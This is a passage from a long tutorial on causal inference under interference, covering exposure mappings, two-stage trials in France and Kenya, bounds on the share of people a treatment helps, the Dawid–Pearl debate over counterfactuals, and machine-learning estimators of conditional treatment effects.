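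A vaccine can also make people who catch a disease less likely to pass it on, but this effect is hard to measure even in a randomised trial. Researchers in Niakhar, Senegal, estimated that vaccinated people with whooping cough were 67% less infectious to their households than unvaccinated people with it. Suppose a trial vaccinates some wives at random and never vaccinates their husbands. The vaccinated wives who still fall ill may be frailer than the unvaccinated wives who do, and frail wives may have frail husbands. Comparing only couples in which the wife would fall ill with or without the vaccine avoids this problem, but the records do not identify all of these couples.

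Researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials, as *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* (2025) notes. The paper defines directly averted cases so that researchers can estimate them from an ordinary one-stage trial, even when people receive the vaccine at different times. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (2025) adapts Hudgens and Halloran's effects to counts of averted cases. A count of directly averted cases leaves out the protection that vaccination gives unvaccinated people. In the cholera example, where the direct effect is 1.30 cases per 1,000, vaccinating half the population would directly avert 0.65 cases per 1,000 people, but this count misses most of the benefit.

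The names of the effects vary between fields. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016), which deals with experiments on households, calls the indirect effect the spillover effect and the total effect the primary effect, so the direct effect is the primary effect minus the spillover effect. It also points out that the overall effect is defined only relative to a particular way of assigning treatment. The effect of vaccinating 50% of a population, for example, depends on how the authority chooses the 50%. Vaccinating children, who may mix more than adults, could have a different overall effect from vaccinating people at random.

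### Exposure mappings for networks

Friendships rarely form separate groups. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) develops a method for networks, motivated by an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. The experimenters chose schools at random to host the programme, then chose students within those schools to take part. A student who did not take part could still learn from friends who did.

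Aronow and Samii summarise everyone's treatments with an *exposure mapping*, a rule that takes the full list of treatments and a unit's own characteristics, such as who its friends are, and returns the unit's exposure. A simple rule for the schools has four exposures, depending on whether a student takes part and whether at least one of the student's friends does. The main assumption is that a student has the same outcome under any two lists that give the student the same exposure. Each student then has four potential outcomes, however large the school is. Aronow and Samii describe this as restoring "a form of SUTVA" for exposures, and they also need consistency to hold for exposures.

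A rule that depends only on a student's own treatment is equivalent to assuming ordinary SUTVA. A rule that gives every list of treatments its own exposure assumes nothing about interference, but it makes average effects of exposures impossible to estimate because one experiment produces only one list. The analyst has to choose a rule between these extremes, using knowledge of how students influence one another.

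Even with a rule that defines exposure groups, randomising the treatment doesn't make those groups comparable. Suppose a school system has 1,600 students, half with three friends and half with one, and a fair coin flip decides whether each student takes part in a programme. Without taking part, students with three friends would score 10 on a measure of support for the programme's aims and students with one friend would score 6, whatever their friends do, so there is no spillover.

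| | Students | Chance of staying out with a friend taking part | Chance of staying out with no friend taking part | Score if they stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three friends | 800 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 10 |
| One friend | 800 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6 |

On average, 350 students with three friends and 200 with one friend don't take part but have a friend who does, and their mean score is 8.5. Another 50 students with three friends and 200 with one friend don't take part and have no friend who does, and their mean is 6.8. An analyst who subtracts these means will report a spillover effect of 1.7 points that doesn't exist, because the difference comes from the first group having a larger share of students with three friends.

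Aronow and Samii correct this by dividing each student's outcome by the probability of the exposure that student received. The estimated average for exposure d is

(1/N) × the sum of Yᵢ / πᵢ(d) over the students whose exposure is d,

where πᵢ(d) is student i's probability of receiving exposure d. The experimenter knows the coins and the friendships, so she can calculate these probabilities exactly or by simulating the assignment thousands of times. Here the average with a friend taking part is (350 × 10/0.4375 + 200 × 6/0.25)/1,600 = 8. The average with no friend taking part is (50 × 10/0.0625 + 200 × 6/0.25)/1,600 = 8. The estimated spillover effect is 0, as it should be.

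The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each of the 50 popular students with no friend taking part represents 16 students, so a few unusual scores can change it substantially. Students with no friends can never receive the spillover exposure, so positivity fails for them and the analyst has to leave them out of the comparison. The method also needs exposures to be mostly independent across students, which would fail if one prominent student's treatment changed everybody's exposure.

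Exposure mappings are useful in observational studies too. Guanglei Hong and Stephen Raudenbush (2006) studied the effect of repeating kindergarten in schools that held back many children and in schools that held back few. They assumed that other children's treatments affected a child only through which type of school it was. Repeating the year lowered reading scores by an estimated 8.2 points in schools that held back few children and 8.9 points in schools that held back many, where a standard deviation was 13.5 points. The effect of a child's own treatment therefore hardly depended on the type of school. These are direct effects, so promoted children might still have learned more or less when the school held back many of their classmates, which would be an indirect effect.

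If the mapping is wrong, the estimate depends on the design, as the household experiment showed. The four-exposure rule treats a student with one friend in the programme like a student with three, which may not be true. In their 2025 paper, Aronow and colleagues accept that analysts will often get the mapping wrong, and define a target that exists even then, the difference between a unit's expected potential outcomes under two exposures. The −1, +1 and 0 in the household example are the values of this quantity under the three designs. Aronow and colleagues prove that inverse-probability estimators, including some that adjust for covariates, are unbiased for it even when NURVA fails. The experimenter can therefore always estimate a well-defined quantity, but it depends on how the experiment assigns treatment and may have the opposite sign under another design.

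### What the ordinary estimate measures when interference is unknown

Researchers often don't know the network, or didn't think about interference until the experiment was over. Imbens and Rubin warn in their textbook that causal inference "is generally impossible without no-interference assumptions". Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, agree that some assumption is necessary but think the usual view greatly exaggerates the problem.

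They start from the effect of changing one unit's treatment while everyone else's stays as it is. For Ann, whose headache went away only if she and Ben both took aspirin, that effect is 0 when Ben goes without and −1 when he takes his. If a fair coin decides for Ben, her expected effect is −0.5. Sävje and colleagues average these expected effects over all units and call the result the *expected average treatment effect* (EATE):

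EATE = the average over units i of E[Yᵢ(1; W₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0; W₋ᵢ)],

where W₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's treatments and E averages over the lists the experiment could produce. When there is no interference, the EATE is the ATE.

The EATE differs from the effect of treating everyone rather than no one. Giving aspirin to both Ann and Ben rather than to neither changes Ann's outcome by −1, twice her expected effect. Her expected effect also depends on the design, and would be −0.9 if Ben had a 90% chance of getting aspirin. Sävje and colleagues show that an EATE is still informative about designs close to the one that produced it. Estimating the effect of treating everyone is much harder, and they cite a proof by Guillaume Basse and Edoardo Airoldi that, under similar conditions, no estimator is guaranteed to approach that effect as the sample grows.

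Their main result is reassuring for anyone who has already run a trial and ignored interference. If the experimenter flips a coin for each unit, or treats a fixed number of units chosen at random, the ordinary difference in means approaches the EATE in large samples, provided the average amount of interference doesn't grow too quickly with the sample size. Roughly, each person may affect a few others, but one person's treatment can't noticeably change everyone's outcome. The analyst needn't know who affects whom. In trials of campaigns to get people to vote, for example, researchers have usually assumed no interference, although voters clearly influence their families and neighbours. On this account, those trials estimated the EATE.

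The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the design, however. The EATE in the phone-call household is 0 under all three designs, because a person's own call never changes that person's vote. Flipping a separate coin for each person gave the right answer, but choosing one person in each household to call gave −1. The latter is a paired experiment in which each person's partner is the one who affects them. Sävje and colleagues prove that paired designs remain reliable only if the pairs don't line up too closely with the interference. This is a problem because experimenters like to pair similar people, who are often neighbours or siblings.

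Even when the estimate is sound, the usual confidence interval may be too narrow, because interference makes outcomes depend on one another in ways the standard formula does not account for. Sävje and colleagues propose wider intervals, but choosing the right width requires some idea of how much interference there is.

Researchers can also learn something about spillovers from a single experiment without specifying a policy. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) defines an average direct effect of a unit's treatment on its own outcome and an average indirect effect on everyone else's. When a separate coin flip decides each unit's treatment, the sum of the two is the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. In the phone-call household, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is +1, so raising everyone's chance of a call by one percentage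 point raises turnout by one point.

R. A. Fisher's randomisation test avoids the problem because its null hypothesis, that the treatment changes nobody's outcome, also rules out interference. Paul Rosenbaum applied this idea to an experiment in which 15 people received different wrinkle injections on the two sides of the face, where pain on one side could easily influence how the other felt. All 15 reported less pain on the side whose preparation contained alcohol. If the preparation had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 trials (1/2¹⁵). The test needs no model of how one side of the face affects the other, but rejecting the hypothesis gives only limited information about the size of the effect.

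### Job counselling in France and the people left out

In a tight labour market, helping one person write a better application may get that person a job that somebody else would have got. Economists call this *displacement*, and it is one kind of general equilibrium effect. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured it in a French programme for unemployed graduates under 30. Private firms gave them intensive counselling, with about 30 job seekers per caseworker instead of 120.

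The experiment had the two stages that Hudgens and Halloran proposed. Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local employment agencies into 47 sets of five similar agencies. Within each set, they randomly assigned the agencies to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their eligible job seekers, with one agency at each rate. They then randomly chose which job seekers at each agency would receive the offer. Job seekers at the 0% agencies, whom the researchers call the "super control" group, neither received the offer nor competed locally with anyone who did.

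In slides from 2012, Crépon and colleagues reported the effects on the share of unemployed participants who found a lasting fixed-term job. The baseline share was about 21%.

| Percentage-point difference | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the programme, against others in the same areas | 2.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Not offered it, against people in areas without the programme | −0.9 | −3.9 | 0.8 |
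| Offered it, against people in areas without the programme | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The rows give the direct, indirect and total effects, in that order. An ordinary trial, which randomises individuals within an area, would have estimated only the direct effect, a gain of 5.1 points for men. But men who got the offer did only 1.2 points better than men in areas without the programme, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The other 3.9 points came from worse results for men in the programme areas who did not get the offer.

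Displacement was larger in areas with weak labour markets, where men without the offer lost an estimated 5.5 points, compared with 1.7 elsewhere. It was also larger where educated job seekers competed mainly with one another. In the quarter of markets where this was most pronounced, men with the offer did 8.9 points better than their neighbours without it, but those neighbours lost 10.6 points, so even men who got the offer were no better off than men in areas without the programme.

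How far to trust this pattern is a matter of judgement. Across all participants, the estimated displacement is 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the evidence for displacement comes from men and from particular markets. Crépon and colleagues were surprised to find none among women and could not explain it. Dividing a sample into enough groups is likely to produce a large estimate in one of them by chance, although economic theory does predict displacement in weak markets. The figures may also be too small, because the counselled graduates may have taken jobs from older or less educated people, whom the comparison left out.

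Crépon and colleagues roughly calculated that the programme created about two jobs for the people it counselled for every job the others lost. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policy, people who received the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months, but this advantage had disappeared after twelve. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

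### Cash transfers in Kenya and the neighbours who gained

Interference hid a benefit in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave one-time transfers of about $1,000, three quarters of a typical year's household spending, to more than 10,500 poor households. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied what the money did to everyone else. (One of the five economists, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

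They, too, randomised in two stages. They grouped the area's 653 villages into 68 clusters. In 33 randomly chosen clusters, two thirds of the villages received transfers, and in the other 35, one third did. Within a treated village, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, received the money. In these villages the transfers amounted to more than 15% of a year's economic output at the programme's peak.

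Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they would have without the programme. Recipients' spending had risen by a similar amount. Someone who compared the two groups could therefore have found almost no difference and wrongly concluded that $1,000 has little lasting effect on a poor family's spending. Non-recipients' extra income came mainly from wages, as recipients spent their money at local businesses. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, so inflation explains little of the gains. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50.

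A common remedy for spillovers is to treat whole villages and assume that villages don't affect one another, which is partial interference with the village as the group. That assumption looks wrong in Egger and colleagues' study of cash transfers, where the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages and walked to the same markets as their residents. Business revenues rose with the amount of money that reached the surrounding area, not just with transfers to the owner's own village. Egger and colleagues therefore measured exposure as the cash per person distributed in the household's own village and in rings around it, each two kilometres wide. They used the data to choose how many rings to include, and for almost every outcome they included only the innermost one.

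This choice of exposure also assumes that the money did not raise incomes throughout the study area. If it had, the villages farthest from any transfers would have gained too, and every estimate would be relative to that shared gain. Egger and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that such an effect would probably have the same sign as the nearby effects, so their estimates would be too low. Adding a second and third ring changed the main results little but made the standard errors much larger.

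The experiment covers only treatment assignments that leave at least a third of the villages in every cluster without transfers, and donors outside the region funded it. A national scheme would give cash to far more people and would have to raise the money, probably by taxing some of the people who shop in those markets. The Kenyan transfers came to less than 0.1% of national output, so they couldn't noticeably move interest rates or the exchange rate, but a national scheme might. Egger and colleagues also suspect that local businesses had spare capacity, such as a mill owner waiting for customers to bring grain, which let output grow without pushing up prices. If a larger programme used up that capacity, more of the money would go into higher prices, and non-recipients would lose first.

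## What potential outcomes assert that no data can check

Suppose that SUTVA and consistency hold in a drug trial, and that a coin flip decides who gets the drug. With enough patients, the investigator can learn what share of the population would recover with the drug and what share would recover without it, but not whether the same people would recover in both cases.

Take two large populations, and describe each by a typical hundred of its members.

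| Type of person | With the drug | Without it | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | Recovers | Recovers | 50 | 0 |
| Helped | Recovers | Doesn't | 0 | 50 |
| Harmed | Doesn't | Recovers | 0 | 50 |
| Never recovers | Doesn't | Doesn't | 50 | 0 |

Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone in one population, while in another, half the people recover only if they take it and the other half recover only if they don't. In both populations, 50 people in 100 recover if everyone takes the drug and 50 recover if no one does, so a large trial in either will show about 50% recovery in both arms.

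The trial reveals the distribution of Y(1) and the distribution of Y(0), but not their *joint distribution*, meaning how many people have each pair of values, because we observe at most one of the two values for each patient. Matching doesn't help. As *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* points out, even perfectly matched patients in opposite arms are two people, and each shows only one outcome. For the same reason, Neyman couldn't estimate the correlation for his plots.

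(There is one wrinkle. If a trial enrolled exactly 100 people with these types, and treated 50 of them, the second population would always give equal numbers of recoveries in the two arms, while in the first the recoveries would always add up to 50. That is a real clue, but only to someone who already knows that these are the only two possibilities. A hundred people with 25 of each type could produce either pattern.)

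### Bounds on the share of people a treatment helps

The two recovery rates do rule some pairings out. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. The gap of 30 points equals the share of people the drug helps minus the share it harms, so it must help at least 30%. Anyone it helps must also recover with the drug, which only 70% do, and fail to recover without it, which only 60% do. So it helps at most 60%. If p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment, the general rule is

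max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, and nobody can narrow them using the two rates alone, because a possible population sits at each end.

| | Helped | Always recover | Harmed | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people helped | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Most people helped | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Both rows give 70 recoveries with the drug and 40 without. The share harmed is always 30 points below the share helped, and it lies between 0 and 30%.

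An investigator who assumes that the drug harms nobody, an assumption called *monotonicity*, gets a single value of 30% for the share of patients helped. Results for subgroups can sometimes refute the assumption. Suppose half the patients are men, who recover 90% of the time with the drug and 20% without it, and half are women, who recover 50% of the time with it and 60% without. The overall recovery rates are still 70% and 40%, but the drug must harm at least 10% of the women. Applying the bounds to each sex separately and then averaging gives an overall share helped of between 35% and 60%. Splitting the patients further might narrow the range again, but it shrinks to a single value only if the bounds meet in every group, as they do when everyone in a group recovers with the drug.

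It is easier to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient recovers while a *different*, untreated patient doesn't, which here is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. This differs from the chance that the drug helps a patient, which could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, though the two are easy to confuse.

Similar bounds, due to Makarov, exist for outcomes measured on a scale, such as years of survival. For these outcomes the average effect can also mislead because a few large gains can make it positive even when most people don't benefit. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* gives an invented distribution of individual effects with a positive average in which the treatment benefits only 49.75% of people.

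### Which questions depend on the pairing

For the drug with recovery rates of 70% and 40%, some of the obvious questions have exact answers and others don't.

| Question | Does the pairing matter? | What a large trial can establish |
|---|---|---|
| How many more people would recover if everyone took the drug? | No | 30 in every 100 |
| Which policy, drug or no drug, gives more recoveries? | No | The drug |
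| What share of people does the drug help? | Yes | Between 30% and 60% |
| What share does it harm? | Yes | Between 0 and 30% |
| Did the drug cause this treated patient's recovery? | Yes | A probability between 43% and 86% |

The last row comes from the 70 in every 100 treated patients who recover. Between 30 and 60 of those 70, or 43% to 86%, would not have recovered without the drug. A civil court usually asks whether it is more likely than not that a patient would not have recovered without the treatment, and this range includes values both below and above 50%. A larger trial would not settle the question.

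*Causal Inference*, a comparison of three frameworks, uses a bet to distinguish *interventional* questions, about what happens when someone acts, from *counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened in a case whose result you already know. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional question is whether guessing heads rather than tails changes your expected winnings. It doesn't, since either guess wins half the time. The counterfactual question is whether you would have won this flip if you had guessed tails, and you would have. We can answer both because we know that your guess doesn't affect the coin, but we seldom know anything comparable about a drug.

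### Dawid's objection: decisions don't need pairs

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that a theory of causal effects shouldn't assume a pairing that no data can reveal. He objected that an investigator's conclusions may depend on a model of how the counterfactual outcome relates to the observed one, though nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome or test the model. He considered counterfactuals "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for learning the likely effects of a treatment. He also thought it fatalistic to suppose that, before taking anything, each person already has a fixed response to the drug and a fixed response to its absence.

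Dawid's alternative starts from a decision. His example in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020; journal version 2021) is a person with a headache who is considering aspirin. There is one outcome, Y, the time until the headache goes, and it has two probability distributions, one if she takes the aspirin and one if she doesn't. She assigns a loss to each possible duration and picks the action with the smaller expected loss. She can estimate the first distribution by giving aspirin to a large group of people with headaches like hers, and the second by withholding it from another such group.

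She never needs to know how long her headache would have lasted without the aspirin given how long it lasted with it. The difference between the means of the two distributions is the ATE. The drug with recovery rates of 70% and 40% shows why the pairing of outcomes doesn't affect the decision. A patient who doesn't know her own type has a 70% chance of recovery if she takes the drug and a 40% chance if she refuses, whichever row of the second table describes the population.

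Dawid insists on calling these distributions hypothetical, not counterfactual, because the decision-maker hasn't acted yet and nothing she considers contradicts a known fact. Most of the literature ignores the distinction, and he has complained that a workshop on "Counterfactual Prediction" dealt only with forecasting how new patients would do under various treatments.

In *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2024) calls the individual effect "not merely unnecessary but metaphysical – and not in a good way". He compares the pair of potential outcomes to something no statistician would do with an ordinary model. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads. One could imagine that each toss has a result for every possible value of that chance, all at once, and then ask how the results are correlated. The correlations would be unknowable,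 and they aren't needed to estimate the coin's bias.

Shafer (2001), in *Comments on "Estimating Causal Effects" by Maldonado and Greenland*, suggested that an average effect might be well defined even where individual effects are not. If recovery is partly a matter of chance, a 70% recovery rate could be a fact about the drug even though there is no fact about what would have happened to a particular patient.

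### SUTDA beside SUTVA

Dawid still needs to rule out interference, and does so with the *stable unit treatment distribution assumption* (SUTDA). It requires that, for any group of people, the joint distribution of their outcomes depends only on the treatments given to that group. For a single person, the probabilities of her outcomes must depend only on her own treatment, whereas SUTVA requires that the outcome itself depend only on that treatment.

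SUTDA can hold even when SUTVA fails. Suppose Ann takes no aspirin, and someone tosses a fair coin that nobody sees. Her headache goes away on heads if Ben takes nothing, and on tails if he takes a tablet. Ben's tablet always changes Ann's outcome, so SUTVA fails. But her chance of recovery is one half whatever he does, so SUTDA holds. No trial could detect this kind of interference, and it would make no difference to anyone deciding about aspirin.

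Both conditions fail in the room where Ben's complaining keeps Ann's headache going, because his tablet alters her chances of recovery. Dawid accepts that SUTDA excludes herd immunity too, so the weaker condition doesn't help with the spillovers that vaccines and cash transfers produce. Its advantage is mostly logical. If SUTVA fails, the symbol Y(1) has no definite meaning for Ann, so the theory lacks the terms to describe her outcome under treatment. The distribution of Ann's outcome given her treatment and Ben's still has a meaning when SUTDA fails, so one can report that both treatments matter.

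### Why Pearl, Robins and Greenland kept counterfactuals

Pearl's *Comment*, printed alongside Dawid's 2000 paper, contrasted two questions that Dawid had distinguished. Answering "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" requires only the two distributions. Answering "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" requires the pairing, and Pearl challenged Dawid to write that question down without counterfactuals. In a 2024 reply to other critics, Dawid more or less conceded the point by saying that potential outcomes "seem unavoidable" for questions of the second kind, though he thinks such questions account for a small part of how people use potential outcomes.

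Pearl also argued that counterfactuals have empirical content. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a different current. Nobody can run two currents through the resistor at once, but physicists still test the law. Similarly, Pearl proposed testing the second aspirin question by following people through repeated headaches, to see whether aspirin is more likely than average to help someone it has helped before.

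The two populations at the start of this section show how such a test could work. Suppose each person takes the drug for one episode of illness and nothing for another. In the first population, half the people would recover both times and half neither time, whereas in the second, everyone would recover exactly once. So the data can distinguish the two populations, but only if each person's type stays the same from one episode to the next. If everyone had an independent, even chance of recovery in each episode, a quarter would recover both times, a quarter neither time, and half once. Pearl thinks the assumption that people don't change is testable in principle, and he may be right for headaches. But the method doesn't work when the outcome is death, or when the treatment is an operation a person can have only once.

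Pearl's broader complaint was that Dawid wanted to ban a useful tool because someone might misuse it, which was like banning division to keep people from dividing by zero. Pearl also observed that statisticians could have derived methods such as propensity scores without counterfactuals, but hadn't. This is a good argument for letting people think in terms of pairs of potential outcomes, but it gives no reason to believe any particular claim about how those outcomes are paired.

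Robins and Greenland objected that Dawid had concentrated on randomised experiments in which everyone takes the assigned treatment, though most studies aren't like that. They conceded that counterfactuals are often vague but argued that vague ones can still be useful. In a trial where a third of the patients never take their tablets, for example, the question "What would have happened if they had all taken them?" doesn't specify who would have persuaded them or how. But a patient who intends to take the tablets learns more from a rough answer to it than from an exact figure for the effect of being prescribed them. In their later textbook, Robins and Hernán similarly require only that treatments be *sufficiently* well defined.

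Dawid's distribution of Y "if she takes the drug" is as vague as a potential outcome until someone says what taking it involves, so vagueness doesn't count against potential outcomes alone. The two approaches differ over such trials in what they can express. One can state bounds on the average effect of the tablets without counterfactuals, and Pearl reports that Dawid accepted such bounds as legitimate. But to define the effect among people who would take the tablets if assigned to them but not otherwise, one has to consider two responses from the same person.

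### Graphs that use one outcome at a time

Thomas Richardson and James Robins keep potential outcomes but give up the pairs, using the *single-world intervention graph*. An ordinary causal graph might have arrows from the severity of an illness to the treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. To represent giving everyone the drug, they split the treatment into two halves. One half is the treatment the patient would have received anyway, and it keeps the arrow from severity. The other half is the fixed value W = 1, and it keeps the arrow to recovery, which they relabel Y(1).

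The graph for giving everyone the drug contains Y(1) but not Y(0), and the graph for withholding it from everyone contains Y(0) but not Y(1). The first graph implies that, among equally ill patients, Y(1) is independent of the treatment they would otherwise have had, and the second implies the same for Y(0). These two independences are all the ignorability needed to identify the ATE, because the derivation replaces E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)] separately. Many textbooks instead assume that treatment is independent of the *pair* (Y(0), Y(1)), a stronger assumption that is unnecessary for averages.

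In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins object to an assumption that users of Pearl's structural models typically make, that the unexplained influences on different variables are independent of one another. They argue that nobody can test this assumption, and that it identifies causal quantities which no randomised experiment on the observed variables could. An example is the part of smoking's effect on heart disease that doesn't pass through blood pressure, defined as the effect of making a person smoke while keeping his blood pressure at whatever it would have been had he not smoked. To know that blood pressure level, an experimenter would have to see the same person both as a smoker and as a non-smoker.

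Their main result is that their graphs have the same mathematical structure as a slightly reformulated version of Dawid's theory. Dawid had already matched most of the terms in a 2020 comparison.

| Potential outcomes | Dawid's version |
|---|---|
| Distribution of Y(w) | Distribution of Y when someone sets the treatment to w |
| Y(w) is independent of the treatment a person would have chosen | When someone sets the treatment to w, the distribution of Y is the same whatever the person would have chosen |
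| Joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) | Nothing corresponds |

Dawid agreed that the remaining differences are "few and largely inconsequential", but he and Richardson and Robins disagree about whether a model must include the treatment a person would have chosen. Richardson and Robins imagine a company that sells a dietary supplement and finds that people who take it have lower cholesterol. The company hires a firm to run a trial, and the firm, hoping for more work, rigs the measuring software so that its results match the company's. The distribution of recorded cholesterol is then the same among people who chose the supplement and people assigned to it. A version of Dawid's model with only the treatment, the outcome and a label for who set the treatment can't distinguish this from an honest trial of a supplement that works. Adding the treatment each person would have chosen exposes the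 difference, because within the trial, people who would have bought the supplement anyway may differ from those who wouldn't.

Dawid replied that the simpler model is not spurious, because the treatment label stands for a particular intervention, including the rigged software, and the model correctly predicts the reading anyone would get from that intervention. His logic is right, but few people want to know what a rigged machine would display. Users of potential outcomes would call the example a failure of consistency, while Dawid would call it a badly chosen intervention. Both sides must describe what the trial did to people before they can use its numbers, so giving up pairs of potential outcomes does not solve the problem of hidden versions of treatment.

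### Whether harm should count for more

The dispute has since reached medical practice. Pearl and collaborators proposed choosing treatments for individual patients by considering what would have happened under a different treatment as well as what does happen. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called the approach "dangerously misguided" and defended the older method of considering only the outcomes people actually get.

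The disagreement matters if a doctor thinks it worse to harm a patient who would have recovered than to fail to save one who would not. For the drug with recovery rates of 70% and 40%, suppose the doctor gives each person harmed three times the weight of each person helped. If the drug helps 30 people in 100 and harms nobody, the score is +30. If it helps 60 and harms 30, the score is 60 − 90 = −30, and by this rule the doctor should withhold it. Trials can't distinguish these cases. In the second case, withholding the drug leaves a patient with a 40% chance of recovery when she could have had 70%. That is very hard to justify to her, and I think Dawid and Senn have the better argument.

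The pairing could still matter to researchers, because it determines how much they could gain by learning to tell patients apart. If the drug harms nobody, even perfect selection of patients would yield at most 70% recovery, since 30 people in 100 never recover with or without it. If it helps 60 and harms 30, a test that identified those 30 would let doctors treat everyone else, and all 100 would recover. To find out, researchers would have to look for features that predict who benefits and compare recovery rates with and without the drug among people who share them.

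## Training models to predict individual treatment effects

Researchers who want to know which patients benefit from a treatment increasingly train machine learning models on past records. The usual target is the *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE), the average effect among units that share the covariate values x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Averaging τ(x) over the population gives the ATE. In the large hospital whose patients were half frail and half sturdy, surgery has a CATE of 5 years for frail patients and −1 year for sturdy ones. The 5 years is an average, since some frail patients would gain 6 years and others 4. Most models that claim to predict individual effects also predict averages for people who look alike in the data. Yao, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Causal Inference*, note that some authors nevertheless treat the CATE and the individual treatment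 effect as the same thing.

### Two models and a subtraction

The simplest method, the T-learner ("T" for two), fits one model of the outcome, m₁, to the treated units and another, m₀, to the untreated units. For a new person with covariates x, the predicted effect is m₁(x) − m₀(x). Either model can be a linear regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network. With enough records from the surgeon who operated on 80% of frail patients and 20% of sturdy ones, the T-learner gives the correct effects, 5 for frail patients and −1 for sturdy ones.

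Each assumption justifies a particular step.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Use a surgical patient's recorded survival as a training label for Y(1) | Consistency |
| Treat each patient as a separate example, described only by that patient's own covariates and treatment | No interference |
| Use m₀, fitted to patients who took the drug, to predict how surgical patients would have done on it | Ignorability, given the covariates |
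| Learn about each kind of patient from both groups | Positivity |

Machine learning papers call the recorded outcomes *factual* labels. Consistency is easy to overlook because the data have a single outcome column, and nothing in the software distinguishes what happened to a patient from what surgery does to similar patients.

The software also returns an estimate when positivity fails. If the surgeon operates on every frail patient and no sturdy one, m₁ learns only from frail patients and m₀ only from sturdy ones, so neither can learn what difference frailty makes. For every patient, m₁ predicts 6 years and m₀ predicts 7, giving an estimated effect of −1 year even for the frail patients, who would gain five years from surgery.

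Applied researchers often defend the no-interference assumption in a sentence or two. Qiang (2025), in *The impact of extracurricular education on socioeconomic mobility in Japan*, used outcome models and related methods to estimate the effect of private tutoring on later income, education and occupation, and found little overall improvement. Qiang argues that the 7,817 survey respondents were spread so thinly that one respondent's tutoring would not affect another's outcome. That may be true, but a sparse sample does not remove interference from classmates who were not surveyed. If tutoring helps a pupil win a place at a good university partly by moving her ahead of others, its effect depends on how many of them were also tutored, and Qiang cites a national survey in which about 80% of Japanese schoolchildren took part in some out-of-school educational activity.

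Qiang also gives junior and senior tutors as an example of hidden versions of a treatment and recommends assigning tutors at random. Random assignment would make the mixture of tutors the same for every kind of pupil, but a study would still estimate the effect of that mixture.

### Scoring a model when the right answer is missing

Machine learning researchers normally test a model by comparing its predictions with the known answers for held-out examples. For a held-out treated patient, we observe Y(1) and can test m₁, but we never observe Y(1) − Y(0) for any patient. Two accurate outcome models can still give a poor estimate of the effect. Suppose a patient's blood pressure would be 138 with a drug and 140 without it. If m₁ predicts 140 and m₀ predicts 138, each is off by less than 1.5%, but the predicted effect is +2 when the true effect is −2.

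Researchers cannot observe an individual's true treatment effect, so they test these models on simulated outcomes. The best-known benchmark, which the statistician Jennifer Hill published in 2011, starts from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of specialist home visits for young children. Hill kept 25 real characteristics of the children and their mothers, removed a non-random part of the treated group so that it no longer matched the control group, and simulated the test scores. That left 139 treated children and 608 controls, each with a known effect. The standard score is the *precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects* (PEHE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true effects. Despite the word "precision", a lower score is better.

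Other benchmarks simulate outcomes more cautiously. RealCause, for example, fits a statistical model to real data on job training and earnings, then draws both potential outcomes from it. But all these benchmarks calculate a unit's outcome using only that unit's own covariates and treatment, and the treatment has one version. Consistency and SUTVA therefore hold by construction, so a good score doesn't show how well a method would perform if they failed.

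Randomised trials allow a rougher check on real outcomes. Suppose a shop has emailed a random half of its customers. An analyst can rank the customers by predicted effect, take the top tenth, and compare website visits between those who got the email and those who didn't. If the model is useful, the difference should be larger in this group than among customers in general. This tests only the average effect in a group, and only under the conditions of that trial.

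### Learning a representation in which the two groups look alike

If mostly rich patients receive a treatment, m₁ will be unreliable for poor ones. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag designed a neural network for this problem in *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016). Its first layers turn a person's covariates into a new list of numbers, called a *representation*. The network then splits into two "heads", one predicting Y(1) and the other Y(0). Everyone's records update the shared layers, but a treated person's record doesn't update the Y(0) head because it contains no label for Y(0).

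Training also penalises any difference between the distributions of treated and untreated people in the representation. Shalit and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound:

PEHE² ≤ 2 (E₁ + E₀ + B × D − 2σ²).

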